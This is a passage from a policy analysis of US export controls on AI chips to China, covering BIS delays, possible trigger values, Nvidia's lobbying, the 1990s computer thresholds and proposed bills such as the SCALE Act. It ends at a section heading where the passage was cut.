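The result for rented chips depends most on the starting date. Outsiders already regarded the practice as a gap when BIS raised its question in the preamble, though that is arguably too early a start because BIS had yet to learn how much Chinese companies rented. CSET's analysis of the October 2023 rule listed rented access among the main issues that BIS would probably address in the coming year. The full delay is arguably 40 months, because existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence. But Morrison Foerster notes that BIS makes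 "contestable assertions" in the 2026 rule about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. If earlier law already restricted some of these deployments, the gap was smaller than it appears from the dates.

The foundry rule's good rating also depends on where the count starts. The lag is 15 months if counted from BIS's 2023 warning to foundries rather than from the press report.

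BIS took at least 11 months to respond to the A800, the H20, memory and rented chips, whichever starting date in the table is used. Nvidia had the A800 and the H20 ready, at least as samples, about a month after the rules they were designed around, though the August 2022 letter had given it a head start on the A800. Even so, BIS fell well short of Raso and colleagues' standard that a response should be no slower than the change it responds to.

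BIS has a partial excuse for the memory and tool controls because they depended on foreign companies, and CSIS (2025) describes the existing multilateral system as neither flexible nor fast enough for controls of this kind. BIS doesn't have that excuse for the H20. The American government could restrict an American company's chip without any ally's consent, and it finally did so by letter.

### What BIS could have watched

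By early 2025, BIS's Office of Technology Evaluation had a method for judging whether export controls work. The office's director, Kevin Coyne, presents the method in *Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act* as BIS's way of complying with a 2018 law on evidence-based policymaking. The law requires agencies to list the questions they need to answer, the data and methods they will use, and the obstacles they expect.

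Before BIS imposes a control, its analysts are supposed to ask whether foreign companies can supply the same product and how the control would affect Chinese production and American market share. Afterwards, they are supposed to check whether legal trade stopped, how much still passes through third countries, how much is smuggled, and whether enough time has passed to judge the control. After each review, BIS is supposed to go ahead with the control, revise it or leave it alone.

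This is a reasonable list of signposts, and an office is assigned to it. But Coyne gives no threshold at which a finding would lead to revision and no dates for reviewing the chip rules.

The trade figures in Coyne's slides show how useful such a value could have been. China's imports from Malaysia in a customs category that includes GPU servers (computers built around the kind of processor used for AI) rose twelvefold, from $33.6 million in November 2023 to $405 million in December 2024. Over the same period, its imports from Vietnam in another category, which includes the processors themselves, rose from $334 million to $658 million. (The slide gives this increase as 91.4 percent, but the two figures work out to 97 percent.) American exports of GPUs to Malaysia rose from $834,500 in July 2024 to $19.7 million in January 2025. Coyne presented these figures alongside press reports that Chinese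 buyers were getting controlled chips through Malaysia.

If BIS had committed to requiring licences for any country whose monthly shipments of GPU servers to China tripled within about a year and exceeded $100 million, Malaysia would have triggered the requirement by December 2024. BIS did not enforce a country-wide licence requirement for Malaysia until November 2026. By then, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

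The customs category for the Vietnamese imports includes parts and accessories for computers of every kind, so part of the increase may be ordinary trade. Coyne acknowledged the same problem with data on a control on cooling equipment for quantum computers. The nearest customs code covers refrigerator parts in general, and he concluded that the data could not show whether the control worked. He suggested that BIS press for a narrower code. The United States had already created a separate export code for GPUs in January 2024.

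Shortages of money and staff were part of the problem. Raimondo complained in 2023 that BIS's $200 million budget was too small, and *Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit, called on the Commerce Department to improve workforce planning and information sharing. Officials in other departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed licence conditions they had agreed on, without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. A shortage of analysts could explain slow evaluations, but it explains the missing trigger values less well, because officials were already collecting the data and only had to decide what level would matter.

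In January 2024, Romney and Hassan (2024) asked GAO, in *Letter to GAO on Semiconductor Export Controls*, to assess the effectiveness of the chip rules, as a congressional commission on China had recommended. GAO published the resulting study, *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, on December 2, 2024, the day BIS released its memory controls. The study describes how BIS wrote the 2022 and 2023 rules and how companies dealt with them, but its methods section states that GAO "did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives".

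BIS officials also told the auditors that they would publish updates "as necessary", although Raimondo had promised updates at least annually a year earlier. By then the officials knew that companies had redesigned chips to perform slightly below the limits, and they had received 66 notices, roughly one a week, under the procedure for chips just under the licence threshold. BIS could have used these notices to report regularly on how companies were designing chips near the threshold, though the reports would have missed the H20, which needed no notice.

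### The American lead as a signpost

In 2022 Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, so the size of that lead is an obvious candidate for a signpost. The best-known estimates measure the lead in AI models, which the rules affect less directly than the chips he was discussing. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in spring 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

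Estimates from autumn 2026 put open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, three to seven months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the strongest such model on December 3, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a public American model had reached 93 days earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, found a lag of six to seven months for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on cybersecurity tasks alone. On its general index, Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months.

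These figures differ partly because they compare different things. Raschka and Barry compare open models with closed ones, which is a fair substitute for comparing China with the United States only while the best open models are Chinese and China's best models are open. Some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed and available only through their developer's own service.

The choice of tests matters even more. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which were chosen before it saw the results and included two that were not public, V4 Pro performed like a model released eight months earlier. If BIS had set a trigger for the American lead falling below six months, V4 Pro would have met it on DeepSeek's tests but not on CAISI's.

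The answer also depends on the date of the measurement. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. The lag falls abruptly when one does, so an official could get a different answer by waiting a month.

A gap in scores can give a different impression from a gap in months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a 2.7 percent difference between the two countries' best models, taken from Stanford University's yearly AI Index. CAISI's scale makes the distance look much larger. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on it and V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so:

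odds ratio = 3^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. Officials would have to choose one of these scales before setting a trigger based on the lead. They would also be measuring only released models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

No version of the rules up to November 2026 tied a chip threshold to any such measure. The framework's exemption for closed models came closest, but it tracked the best open model from any country and applied to model weights rather than chips. The Commerce Department now has the staff to measure the lead. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the centre's official tasks include assessing "the state of international AI competition", but nobody has publicly connected that work to BIS's thresholds.

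There are good reasons to be cautious about making that connection. The lead depends on talent, training methods and what developers can learn from each other's models, as well as on chips. A shrinking lead could mean that BIS should close gaps in the controls, or that the controls achieve too little to justify their cost. And because the lead normally ranges from four to 14 months, a single release would sometimes set off a trigger at six. BIS could reduce that noise by averaging over several releases.

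Computing power is closer to what the rules control. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. This count is by location, so it leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and probably some of the chips smuggled into China.

BIS left the gaps for the A800, the H20, memory and rented chips all open for longer than the estimated US lead over Chinese models, which averaged seven months.

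### The case for feedback without published triggers

BIS could fairly object that the five questions miss most of the learning that went on. Even the EPA's air quality programme has no trigger values, and officials may have reasons to keep their triggers secret. On this view, the test should be whether evidence reached the people writing the rules and changed what they wrote.

In October 2023, BIS simplified its performance formula in response to comments and technical advice. It also clarified that it had not meant the 2022 rule to cover telecommunications equipment such as internet routers. GAO found that officials had drawn on the Energy Department's expertise in advanced chips, and some of the industry representatives GAO interviewed thought BIS had become better at dealing with their problems. A declared trigger might have led BIS to revise the rule some months earlier, but it would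 not obviously have produced a better formula.

The defence also applies to the foundry rule, in which BIS used what it had learned about deceived foundries, and to the quick correction of the memory-factory definition in January 2025. It partly applies to both the December 2024 package, which used supply-chain data, and the framework, for which BIS had studied the size of training clusters. It is less clear whether it applies to the April 2025 restriction on the H20, because officials named a specific danger, a Chinese supercomputer, but published no evidence for it.

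Comments are limited evidence even where the defence succeeds. GAO sorted the problems raised in 145 comments and a handful of interviews into ten categories, including unclear wording, compliance costs, lost business and too little time to prepare. GAO was looking for compliance problems, so its categories understate how much else the commenters discussed. Still, an American chip company knows much more about what a rule costs it and whether its engineers can follow the text than about how many months the rule adds to a training run in Beijing, and it has no reason to volunteer that number if it is high. BIS therefore received plenty of information about how to write the rule and, as far as the public record shows, little about how well it worked.

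The defence does not cover the withdrawal of the framework, the H20 reversal or the H200 decision. BIS based the withdrawal on harms it expected the framework to cause, and the main new evidence behind the H20 reversal concerned rare earths. Before the H200 decision, officials had set no standard for when a chip like it could be sold. All three changes relaxed the rules, but officials published no finding that the chips had become less dangerous to sell.

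## Lobbying, leadership change and reaction to events as explanations

BIS published no measurement that explains why it relaxed the chip rules three times in 2025. Other possible explanations are that chip companies had asked for all three changes, a new president had taken office, and the United States was bargaining with China over rare earths. Any of these could account for a single decision. The full series of revisions is a better test of these explanations, because Nvidia wanted much the same thing in 2023 as in 2025 and got a different result.

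### Who spent what

Nvidia spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and $4.95 million in 2025, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by the political reform group Issue One. The group counts $6.19 million since Nvidia returned to lobbying in December 2022, which leaves about $600,000 for the period before 2024. By this measure, Nvidia was a minor presence in Washington while the Biden administration wrote its rules. For comparison, Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025.

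The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), the American chipmakers' trade group, reported spending $370,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2023. It later reported quarterly spending of $400,000 in October 2024, $500,000 in April 2025 and $450,000 in April 2026. At those rates it spends $1.5 million to $2 million a year. But the 2023 filing covers nine subjects, including immigration and tax, and export controls appear under only two of them.

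Advocates of tighter controls spend on a similar scale. Anthropic's lobbying spending grew from $210,000 in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, to $3.1 million in 2025. It spent more than that in the first half of 2026, Quartz (2026) reports. Its main subjects that spring included export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted BIS to restrict the H20, has spent $2.81 million lobbying on AI generally, according to the tracking service Legis1.

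Nvidia's quarterly lobbying figures for 2025 are more informative than the yearly totals. The company reported spending $940,000 in the first quarter, according to Quiver Quantitative, and $1.9 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). ICCR, a coalition of shareholders, puts the total for the first three quarters at $3.46 million, which leaves about $620,000 for the second. Subtracting the three-quarter total from the yearly total gives the fourth-quarter figure.

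| Quarter of 2025 | Nvidia's disclosed spending | Main decisions about its exports |
|---|---|---|
| First | $940,000 | None by the new administration |
| Second | About $620,000 | H20 restricted in April; AI Diffusion Framework withdrawn in May |
| Third | About $1.9 million | H20 licences promised in July and issued from August |
| Fourth | About $1.5 million | H200 sales announced in December |

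In the second quarter of 2025, Anthropic outspent Nvidia on lobbying by about $290,000, yet BIS withdrew the framework, which Anthropic supported and Nvidia opposed. If spending had decided these outcomes, that quarter should have been Nvidia's worst. That July, Axios (2025) described Nvidia as "securing major wins in Washington despite spending less".

The company then tripled its spending and hired more lobbying firms. The Vogel Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) took effect on August 5, and a U.S. Senate record shows that another firm, BGR Government Affairs, began working for Nvidia on August 14. Both registrations came after the July reversal, and Nvidia spent about two-thirds of the year's money in the second half. Disclosed spending is therefore a poor explanation for the first two wins. It fits the H200 decision better, which followed two quarters of heavy spending.

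The effect of Nvidia's lobbying in the first quarter is harder to judge. The company's filing for that quarter named interim final rule 00636, the framework's document number, but not the H20. BIS withdrew the framework within weeks. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* concluded that the company's efforts "bore little fruit", because the government had just restricted the H20, but Nvidia may have been lobbying about the framework instead.

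### What the disclosures leave out

ProPublica explains that lobbyists round their figures to the nearest $10,000 and need not report very small amounts, and that some organisations include spending that doesn't belong in a federal report. These errors are too small to matter here. The larger omissions are Nvidia's lobbying of state governments and its support for trade associations, both of which ICCR's shareholders wanted the company to disclose. Filings also list the agencies that lobbyists contacted, but not the officials they met or what they asked for.

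The amount a company spent on lobbying also does not measure how hard it tried. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the April restriction, or about $50 million a day, so its lobbying budget for 2025 equalled less than two and a half hours of those sales. It could have spent a hundred times as much if it had thought more money would help.

Nvidia's most valuable lobbying asset was probably chief executive Jensen Huang's access to President Trump. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, lists a contribution to Trump's inaugural fund, a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, places on presidential trips to the Middle East and Britain, and a donation towards the White House ballroom. It says the access "paid off". Huang has described his role more modestly, as "to inform and to be in service of the president". Both accounts could be true, and outsiders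 cannot tell how much Huang changed Trump's mind and how much he supplied arguments for a decision Trump was already inclined to make.

A newer allegation is that China's Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, partly to shape Jensen Huang's views on selling chips to Chinese firms. The New York Times reported this in October 2026, according to *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal* (Bragg, 2026), which adds that it is unclear whether Alice Huang learned or passed on anything. Jensen Huang's resignation lasted 11 days, and he has since faced questions from Congress about export controls, according to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026).

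Even if the report is right about the ministry's aim, it does little to explain the rules. The Times found that the two were acquainted in December 2023, a year after Nvidia began selling a chip designed for China. The company's commercial interest is enough to explain Huang's position without any influence from Beijing.

### What the industry asked for and what it got

The trade association asked the Biden administration in July 2023 to "refrain from further restrictions", according to TechCentral's *US chip lobby presses Biden over China curbs* (2023). Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that executives of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia were planning to make the case themselves, and the South China Morning Post repeated the report. BIS tightened the thresholds three months later.

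By the end of July 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association said it accepted the need for a "narrowly tailored and multilateral approach" (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). Its *Winning the Chip Race* (2025) called for controls that were "carefully calibrated and targeted". It is hard to judge whether requests this general were met, because BIS described its own rules in almost the same words. The companies' positions on particular decisions are clearer.

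| Revision | What chip companies sought | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | No further restrictions | Tighter thresholds, though most gaming chips stayed free |
| December 2024 | Narrow controls that allies would match | Controls on memory and tools, with 33 countries exempt and China's largest memory maker left off the Entity List |
| January 2025 (framework) | No worldwide licence | A worldwide licence |
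| April 2025 | Continued H20 sales | A licence requirement |
| May 2025 | Repeal of the framework | An end to enforcement and a promise of repeal |
| July 2025 | H20 licences | Licences, in return for 15 percent of revenue |
| December 2025 | Sales of stronger chips to China | The H200 for 25 percent of revenue, but not Blackwell |

The companies lost the main argument four times in a row, then won the next three. Their requests hardly changed, so the requests alone can't explain the results. A good explanation has to account for why officials became more receptive between April and July 2025.

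The pattern can't show that lobbying failed before 2025, because outsiders see only the rule that BIS published, not any stricter draft that a company may have persuaded officials to drop. A company that fails to stop a rule may still narrow what it covers. The exemptions in the December 2024 package look like the result of such bargaining, and they were worth a great deal to the toolmakers that benefited.

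The later wins are ambiguous for a different reason. Kharon, a compliance research firm, noted that BIS "aligned with industry criticisms" when it withdrew the framework. But many others made the same criticisms as Nvidia, and new officials who disliked their predecessors' rule could easily have adopted them, so Nvidia would probably have got that result without spending anything on lobbying. That is harder to say of the H20 and H200 decisions, because they applied to particular products and few others were asking for those sales.

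### Officials before and after January 2025

The Biden and Trump administrations described the purpose of the controls differently. Under Biden, Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead over China. Raimondo told reporters in Beijing in August 2023 that she had refused Chinese requests to ease export controls because the United States did not negotiate on national security. Under Trump, Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to depend on American chips, and Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip. The law firm Mintz (2025) summarized the administration's focus by September 2025 as deregulation and expanding technology exports.

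The new administration did not start out in favour of selling AI chips to China. On his first day in office, Trump ordered a review of export controls to find and eliminate loopholes. At his confirmation hearing nine days later, Lutnick complained that Nvidia's chips had powered DeepSeek's model and promised to be very strong on the subject. If leadership change explains the revisions, new officials should have acted on views they already held. That is true of the framework but not of Lutnick on the H20, since in July he defended selling China a chip of the kind he had complained about in January.

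Changes among the advisers may explain some of this. Sullivan, Raimondo, Estevez and Kendler all left with Biden. So did Tarun Chhabra, who had run technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC) and later joined Anthropic. Matthew Borman, a career official who had long helped run export controls, left BIS early in 2025. The Senate confirmed Kessler as head of the agency in March, less than four weeks before the H20 letter.

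The NSC then lost much of its influence. At the start of April, Trump dismissed David Feith, who held Chhabra's old portfolio and favoured strict controls. Press accounts citing unnamed officials linked the dismissal to questions of loyalty, not to chips. On May 1, Trump removed his national security adviser, Mike Waltz, and gave the job to Marco Rubio, who remained secretary of state. He cut the council's staff later that month. By July, the part of the White House most likely to object to H20 sales was much smaller.

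Feith's departure in particular may deserve little weight, because the government restricted the H20 about a week later.

 The wider thinning of the council fits the timing better, since it fell between the restriction and the reversal.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, gained influence over the same months and also took Nvidia's side in Congress. According to Mintz, he urged senators in September 2025 to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips abroad. Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Issue One points out that Sacks and his firm still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. His spokeswoman has denied that he has a conflict of interest. It isn't obvious which way such a conflict would push him, because American AI companies gain from cheaper chips when fewer go to China.

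Huang's influence had limits too. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed officials, reported that Rubio and other advisers persuaded Trump not to discuss Blackwell sales with Xi in October 2025. If that is right, Huang was one of several people influencing Trump, and permission to sell the H200 was only part of what he had sought.

### The April restriction

The April 2025 letter restricting Nvidia's H20 chip is the hardest decision to attribute to a single cause, because the same officials promised to license the chip three months later. Nvidia's lobbying can explain the promise but not the restriction. A change of president explains neither, since Trump was in office for both.

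Lobbying for tighter controls might explain the first step. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports* describes a letter in which Americans for Responsible Innovation asked BIS to control the chip, citing $16 billion of bulk orders from Chinese companies. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked for the same thing in January. BIS did control the chip, but there is no public sign that officials acted because of these requests.

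The advocates also argued in their letter that a restriction would give the administration leverage in its trade dispute with China. This is roughly what happened. China had just imposed its rare earth controls, and Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent on April 9, the day the government wrote to Nvidia. A bargaining explanation fits both decisions, since officials restricted the chip as the dispute escalated and released it as part of the settlement.

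The administration may, however, have imposed the H20 restriction for security reasons and only later found that it could be used in bargaining. Officials gave a security reason in April, and Bessent and Lutnick described the H20 as part of the bargain only after the reversal, when they needed to defend it. Given the pressure over DeepSeek that had built up since January, this seems more likely than a plan to use the restriction as a bargaining chip from the start, but the public record doesn't rule out such a plan.

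### Discoveries, deadlines and trade talks

Several changes followed prominent events. The foundry rule came 86 days after news of the TSMC chip in Huawei's processor, and the H20 restriction came 11 weeks after DeepSeek released R1. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November 2026 rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, although officials had drafted parts of it 16 months earlier.

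Conspicuous events often produced no change in the rules, though, so officials needed some other reason to act. The best example is the 17 months for which BIS left the H20 unrestricted, and the rise in GPU shipments through Malaysia is another.

Political deadlines prompted rule changes more reliably than discoveries did. BIS issued the December 2024 package, the foundry rule and the AI diffusion framework in Biden's last seven weeks in office. It withdrew the framework on the day Trump arrived in the Gulf, two days before companies had to comply.

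From April 2025 the trade talks became the most important source of deadlines, and the clearest example is a rule about subsidiaries. The Entity List had applied only to the organisations it named, so a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the licence requirements to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations, counting their shares together. If one listed company held 30 percent of a chip designer and another held 25 percent, the designer was covered, even though neither owner had control.

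The ownership rule affected thousands of companies that BIS had never named, and exporters had to work out who owned their customers. BIS had a sound reason for the rule, because naming subsidiaries one at a time is slow and new ones can be registered quickly. The Treasury had used a similar ownership test for financial sanctions for years.

China objected at once. On October 9 it announced much broader controls on rare earths, some of which applied to goods made outside China, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. He met Xi on October 30, and two days later the White House announced that the United States would suspend the subsidiaries rule for a year, while China suspended its October controls. The US suspension was to start on November 10, six weeks after the rule took effect.

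Most accounts of why the chip rules changed rely on anonymous sources, but both governments publicly announced this exchange. Neither government claimed that listed companies had stopped using subsidiaries. The danger the rule addressed was the same in November as in September, but BIS gave up the rule because China had something the United States needed more.

Washington had also lifted its software curbs in early July, a few weeks after imposing them. Including the H20 restriction, the administration imposed and then relaxed three controls during one year's dispute with China. Officials may not have intended any of them as bargaining material at the start, but after the first exchange, Beijing had good reason to treat a new American control as an opening offer and to answer it with a control of its own.

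### How the explanations fit together

Lobbying, leadership change and events explain different aspects of the same decision, so they are only partly competing explanations. The change of leadership best explains why the main direction of policy changed. Under Biden, BIS tightened the rules in every major revision, whatever the industry asked for. Under Trump it tightened some and relaxed others, which suggests that the new officials saw controls as something to trade for magnets, revenue or good relations with the Gulf states, more than they favoured looser controls in themselves.

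That willingness made lobbying more valuable, because officials who are open to trading a control will want to hear what a company can offer, while those who are not have little use for a chief executive's arguments about market share. This would explain why Nvidia got so little from Biden's officials and so much from Trump's, and why it won its first victories in the quarter of 2025 when it spent the least on lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes the industry's method as a mixture of spending, visits and flattery, and the H20 case suggests that the visits mattered more than the spending.

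Events mostly determined when officials acted. In July and November 2025, the rare earth shortage also gave Washington a reason for concessions that it would otherwise have lacked. Lobbying most clearly affected the details, such as the exemptions for toolmakers and the 15 percent that Huang negotiated down from 20.

One weakness of this account is that only one change of administration falls within the period, and many other things changed in the same months. DeepSeek released R1, China restricted rare earths, and newer Nvidia chips replaced the H200 at the top of the range. A second Biden term would have faced the same magnet shortage. Its officials might have held to Raimondo's refusal to negotiate, or they might have found it harder to maintain once China could withhold something the US needed.

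The explanations are hardest to separate for the H200 decision. It came 39 days after Trump met Xi, after the two quarters in which Nvidia spent the most on lobbying, and under officials who had already granted one concession in exchange for a share of the revenue. Reports that Huang lobbied intensely rely largely on unnamed sources. Kessler's stated reason was that technology had changed, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because Blackwell chips were already on sale when Lutnick counted the H200 among the chips China would not get.

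## Export rules that state in advance when they will change

In the 1990s the United States already required licences to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and officials kept raising the threshold as ordinary computers caught up with it. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. According to the Commerce Department, President Clinton decided in 1993 that the government would assess these controls periodically.

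### A lower and an upper bound for computer exports

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) sets out a method for choosing the performance threshold for computer export controls. The lower bound is the performance of the fastest computer that had become so easy to obtain that the United States could no longer keep it from foreign buyers. Controlling anything slower burdens exporters without stopping any buyer. The upper bound comes from a review of how much performance the government's own security work required. It is set by the least demanding use worth protecting, because a higher threshold would let a rival buy a machine that could do that work.

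Suppose computers up to 7,000 MTOPS cannot be controlled and the military tasks that matter require at least 10,000. Any threshold between the two makes sense. If the level that cannot be controlled later passes 10,000, officials must either find a more demanding task to protect or end the control. Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in 1998 in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, asking whether the premises of the control still held and what range of thresholds would satisfy them.

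A government that followed this method would have an adaptive policy, with two signposts and a known response to each. The Clinton administration did use the lower bound. GAO later reported that the 1995 study expected controls below 7,000 MTOPS to become "increasingly ineffectual". In January 1996 the administration raised the threshold for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia to that figure, and more increases followed.

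| Date of change | Licence threshold for China, Russia and similar countries (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, less for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose fourfold in the first four and a half years and almost sevenfold in the next 17 months. The increase sped up because officials had begun to justify it by what buyers could assemble or would soon be able to buy, not because computers were improving that much faster. In January 2001, officials cited clusters of smaller machines. For the next increase, they forecast that computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002, according to IT World Canada.

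Congress had tried to constrain these decisions. GAO explains that a defence act for 1998 required the President to justify each increase by addressing whether other countries sold computers in the newly freed range, what military uses those computers had, and how those uses would affect American security. Congress also imposed a waiting period, which delayed part of the August 2000 changes, according to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). A related law required GAO to assess the President's reasons.

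GAO repeatedly criticized the executive branch's reasoning. In 1998 it found that, except for nuclear weapons, the executive branch had not identified the performance levels at which particular countries could use the computers for military purposes. In 2000 GAO reported that officials had still not clearly stated which security interests the control protected. In March 2001 it found that the latest increase was not adequately justified, partly because the President's report did not cover all the significant military uses at the new level. President Bush more than doubled the threshold in January 2002.

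Officials had therefore kept the lower bound up to date and left the upper one mostly undefined, probably in part because of commercial pressure. Computer makers had the data and the motive to show that a machine was widely available, while no company gained by documenting what a weapons laboratory could do with it. The officials' argument for raising the threshold was also partly circular. They said that computers at the level they had previously approved were now too common to control, but their own approvals had helped make them common.

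The increases may still have been right. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations as a high-performance computer, and a licence threshold for single machines can do little to control such clusters. The law listed what officials had to show to justify an increase, so GAO could object that they had not shown it. But the law didn't block an increase that failed to meet those requirements. In 2006 the government replaced the formula for measuring computers.

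### Indexing to American or Chinese chips

The foundry rule's limits rise on set dates, and the AI Diffusion Framework's exemption for model weights would have expanded as open models improved, but BIS has never tied a chip threshold to a measurement. It could, for example, set the limit for China at half the TPP of the best American chip on sale. If that chip were Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of 36,000, the limit would be 18,000. China could buy Nvidia's H200, at 15,832, but not AMD's MI325X, at 20,800. If a successor with twice the B200's TPP went on sale, the limit would rise to 36,000 and China could buy the B200.

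Such a rule is easy to administer because chipmakers publish the numbers. But it also lets China buy better chips every time Nvidia improves its own, even when China could get nothing comparable elsewhere. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), made this objection in an August 2025 letter to Lutnick. He proposed basing the limit on what Chinese factories can make, so that American companies could sell slightly better chips and keep their customers. He also wanted to cap China's total AI computing power at 10 percent of America's.

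Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill, the *SCALE Act* (2026), which he introduced in the House of Representatives on April 15. The Commerce Department would have to publish measures of Chinese AI hardware, including processing power, link speed and memory, and set a limit at least once a year. The limit could not exceed 110 percent of the performance of the best chip that a Chinese company designs, makes in China and produces in enough volume to meet a quarter of demand, including demand from buyers in Russia, Iran and the other countries of concern.

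Huawei's Ascend 910C shows how this would work. If it met the volume test, its speed at 16 bits and its memory bandwidth would give these highest possible limits:

TPP = 780 × 16 × 1.1 = 13,728

memory bandwidth = 3,200 × 1.1 = 3,520 gigabytes per second

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No: memory too fast |
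| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No: too much computing power |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | No: over on both |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | No: over on both |

The table assumes that a chip must pass on every measure and leaves out link speed. The bill would block even the H20. But Nvidia could sell an H100 with 13 percent of its computing power disabled, and that chip would be almost six times as powerful as an H20 for training. If Huawei then mass-produced a processor 50 percent faster than the 910C, the computing limit would rise to 20,592, above the H200's score.

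The 910C probably fails the volume test, though. Kessler estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025. By May 2026 BIS had approved about 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers. If those approvals and Huawei's output together made up a full year's demand, Huawei would have met at most 19 percent of it. If demand was instead the 3.4 million chips that exporters had asked to sell, Huawei's share would be at most about 6 percent. Some of Huawei's chips might not count at all. Moolenaar himself wrote in December 2025 that the company's flagship chip appeared to come from Taiwan and South Korea. If no Chinese chip qualifies, the bill requires BIS to deny every application.

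The SCALE Act also sets a presumption of denial for any licence that would raise the amount of AI hardware in or accessible to countries of concern above 5 percent of the American total. Epoch AI's figures for computing power since 2022 put China alone at about 14 percent of that total. The moving threshold, the bill's most original feature, would therefore have little effect until the American stock had grown almost threefold relative to China's.

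Under the quarter-of-demand test, a small change in a chip's share of demand can also have a large effect. At 24 percent, Chinese buyers could import nothing, but at 26 percent they could import chips better than Huawei's. The Chinese government could have Huawei divide production among several models, so that none reached a quarter, if it wanted to keep the market for Huawei, or concentrate on a single model if it wanted imports. The bill forbids the department to lower the limit from one year to the next without citing a specific threat, but leaves unclear which provision prevails if a chip that once qualified stops doing so.

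Despite these faults, the SCALE Act specifies how Chinese progress in chip production would affect the rules. BIS promised in 2023 to watch that production but did not say whether progress would tighten or loosen the rules. Under the Act, progress could only loosen them, though the department would still not have to approve anything under a higher limit.

Inside Trade's *Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously* (2025) reported that a technology group praised the original proposal, while security advocates had doubts. One advocate thought it unlikely that Washington could create a dependency "that China desperately wants to avoid". Beijing's handling of the H20 and H200 since then supports their doubts. The American Institute of Physics' June 2026 listing showed no cosponsors for the SCALE Act.

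### American shortages as the trigger

Other bills would make exports depend on whether American customers can get enough chips. The GAIN AI Act, whose text is in the Congressional Record (2025), declared a policy of denying exports of chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and restricting exports of weaker ones as long as American buyers were waiting for the same chips. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the defence bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), but Congress dropped it from the final version.

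An order backlog can serve as a signpost, and officials could set a clear trigger by saying how long a backlog must last. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that American companies shouldn't have to queue behind customers in countries of concern. But a backlog measures conditions in the American market. If data-centre construction slowed and Nvidia had chips to spare, the rule would open exports to China even though selling the chips there had become no safer. Nvidia also decides how many chips to order from TSMC and which customers to serve first, so it has some control over the backlog that would determine whether it could export.

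### The chip provisions in the defence bill

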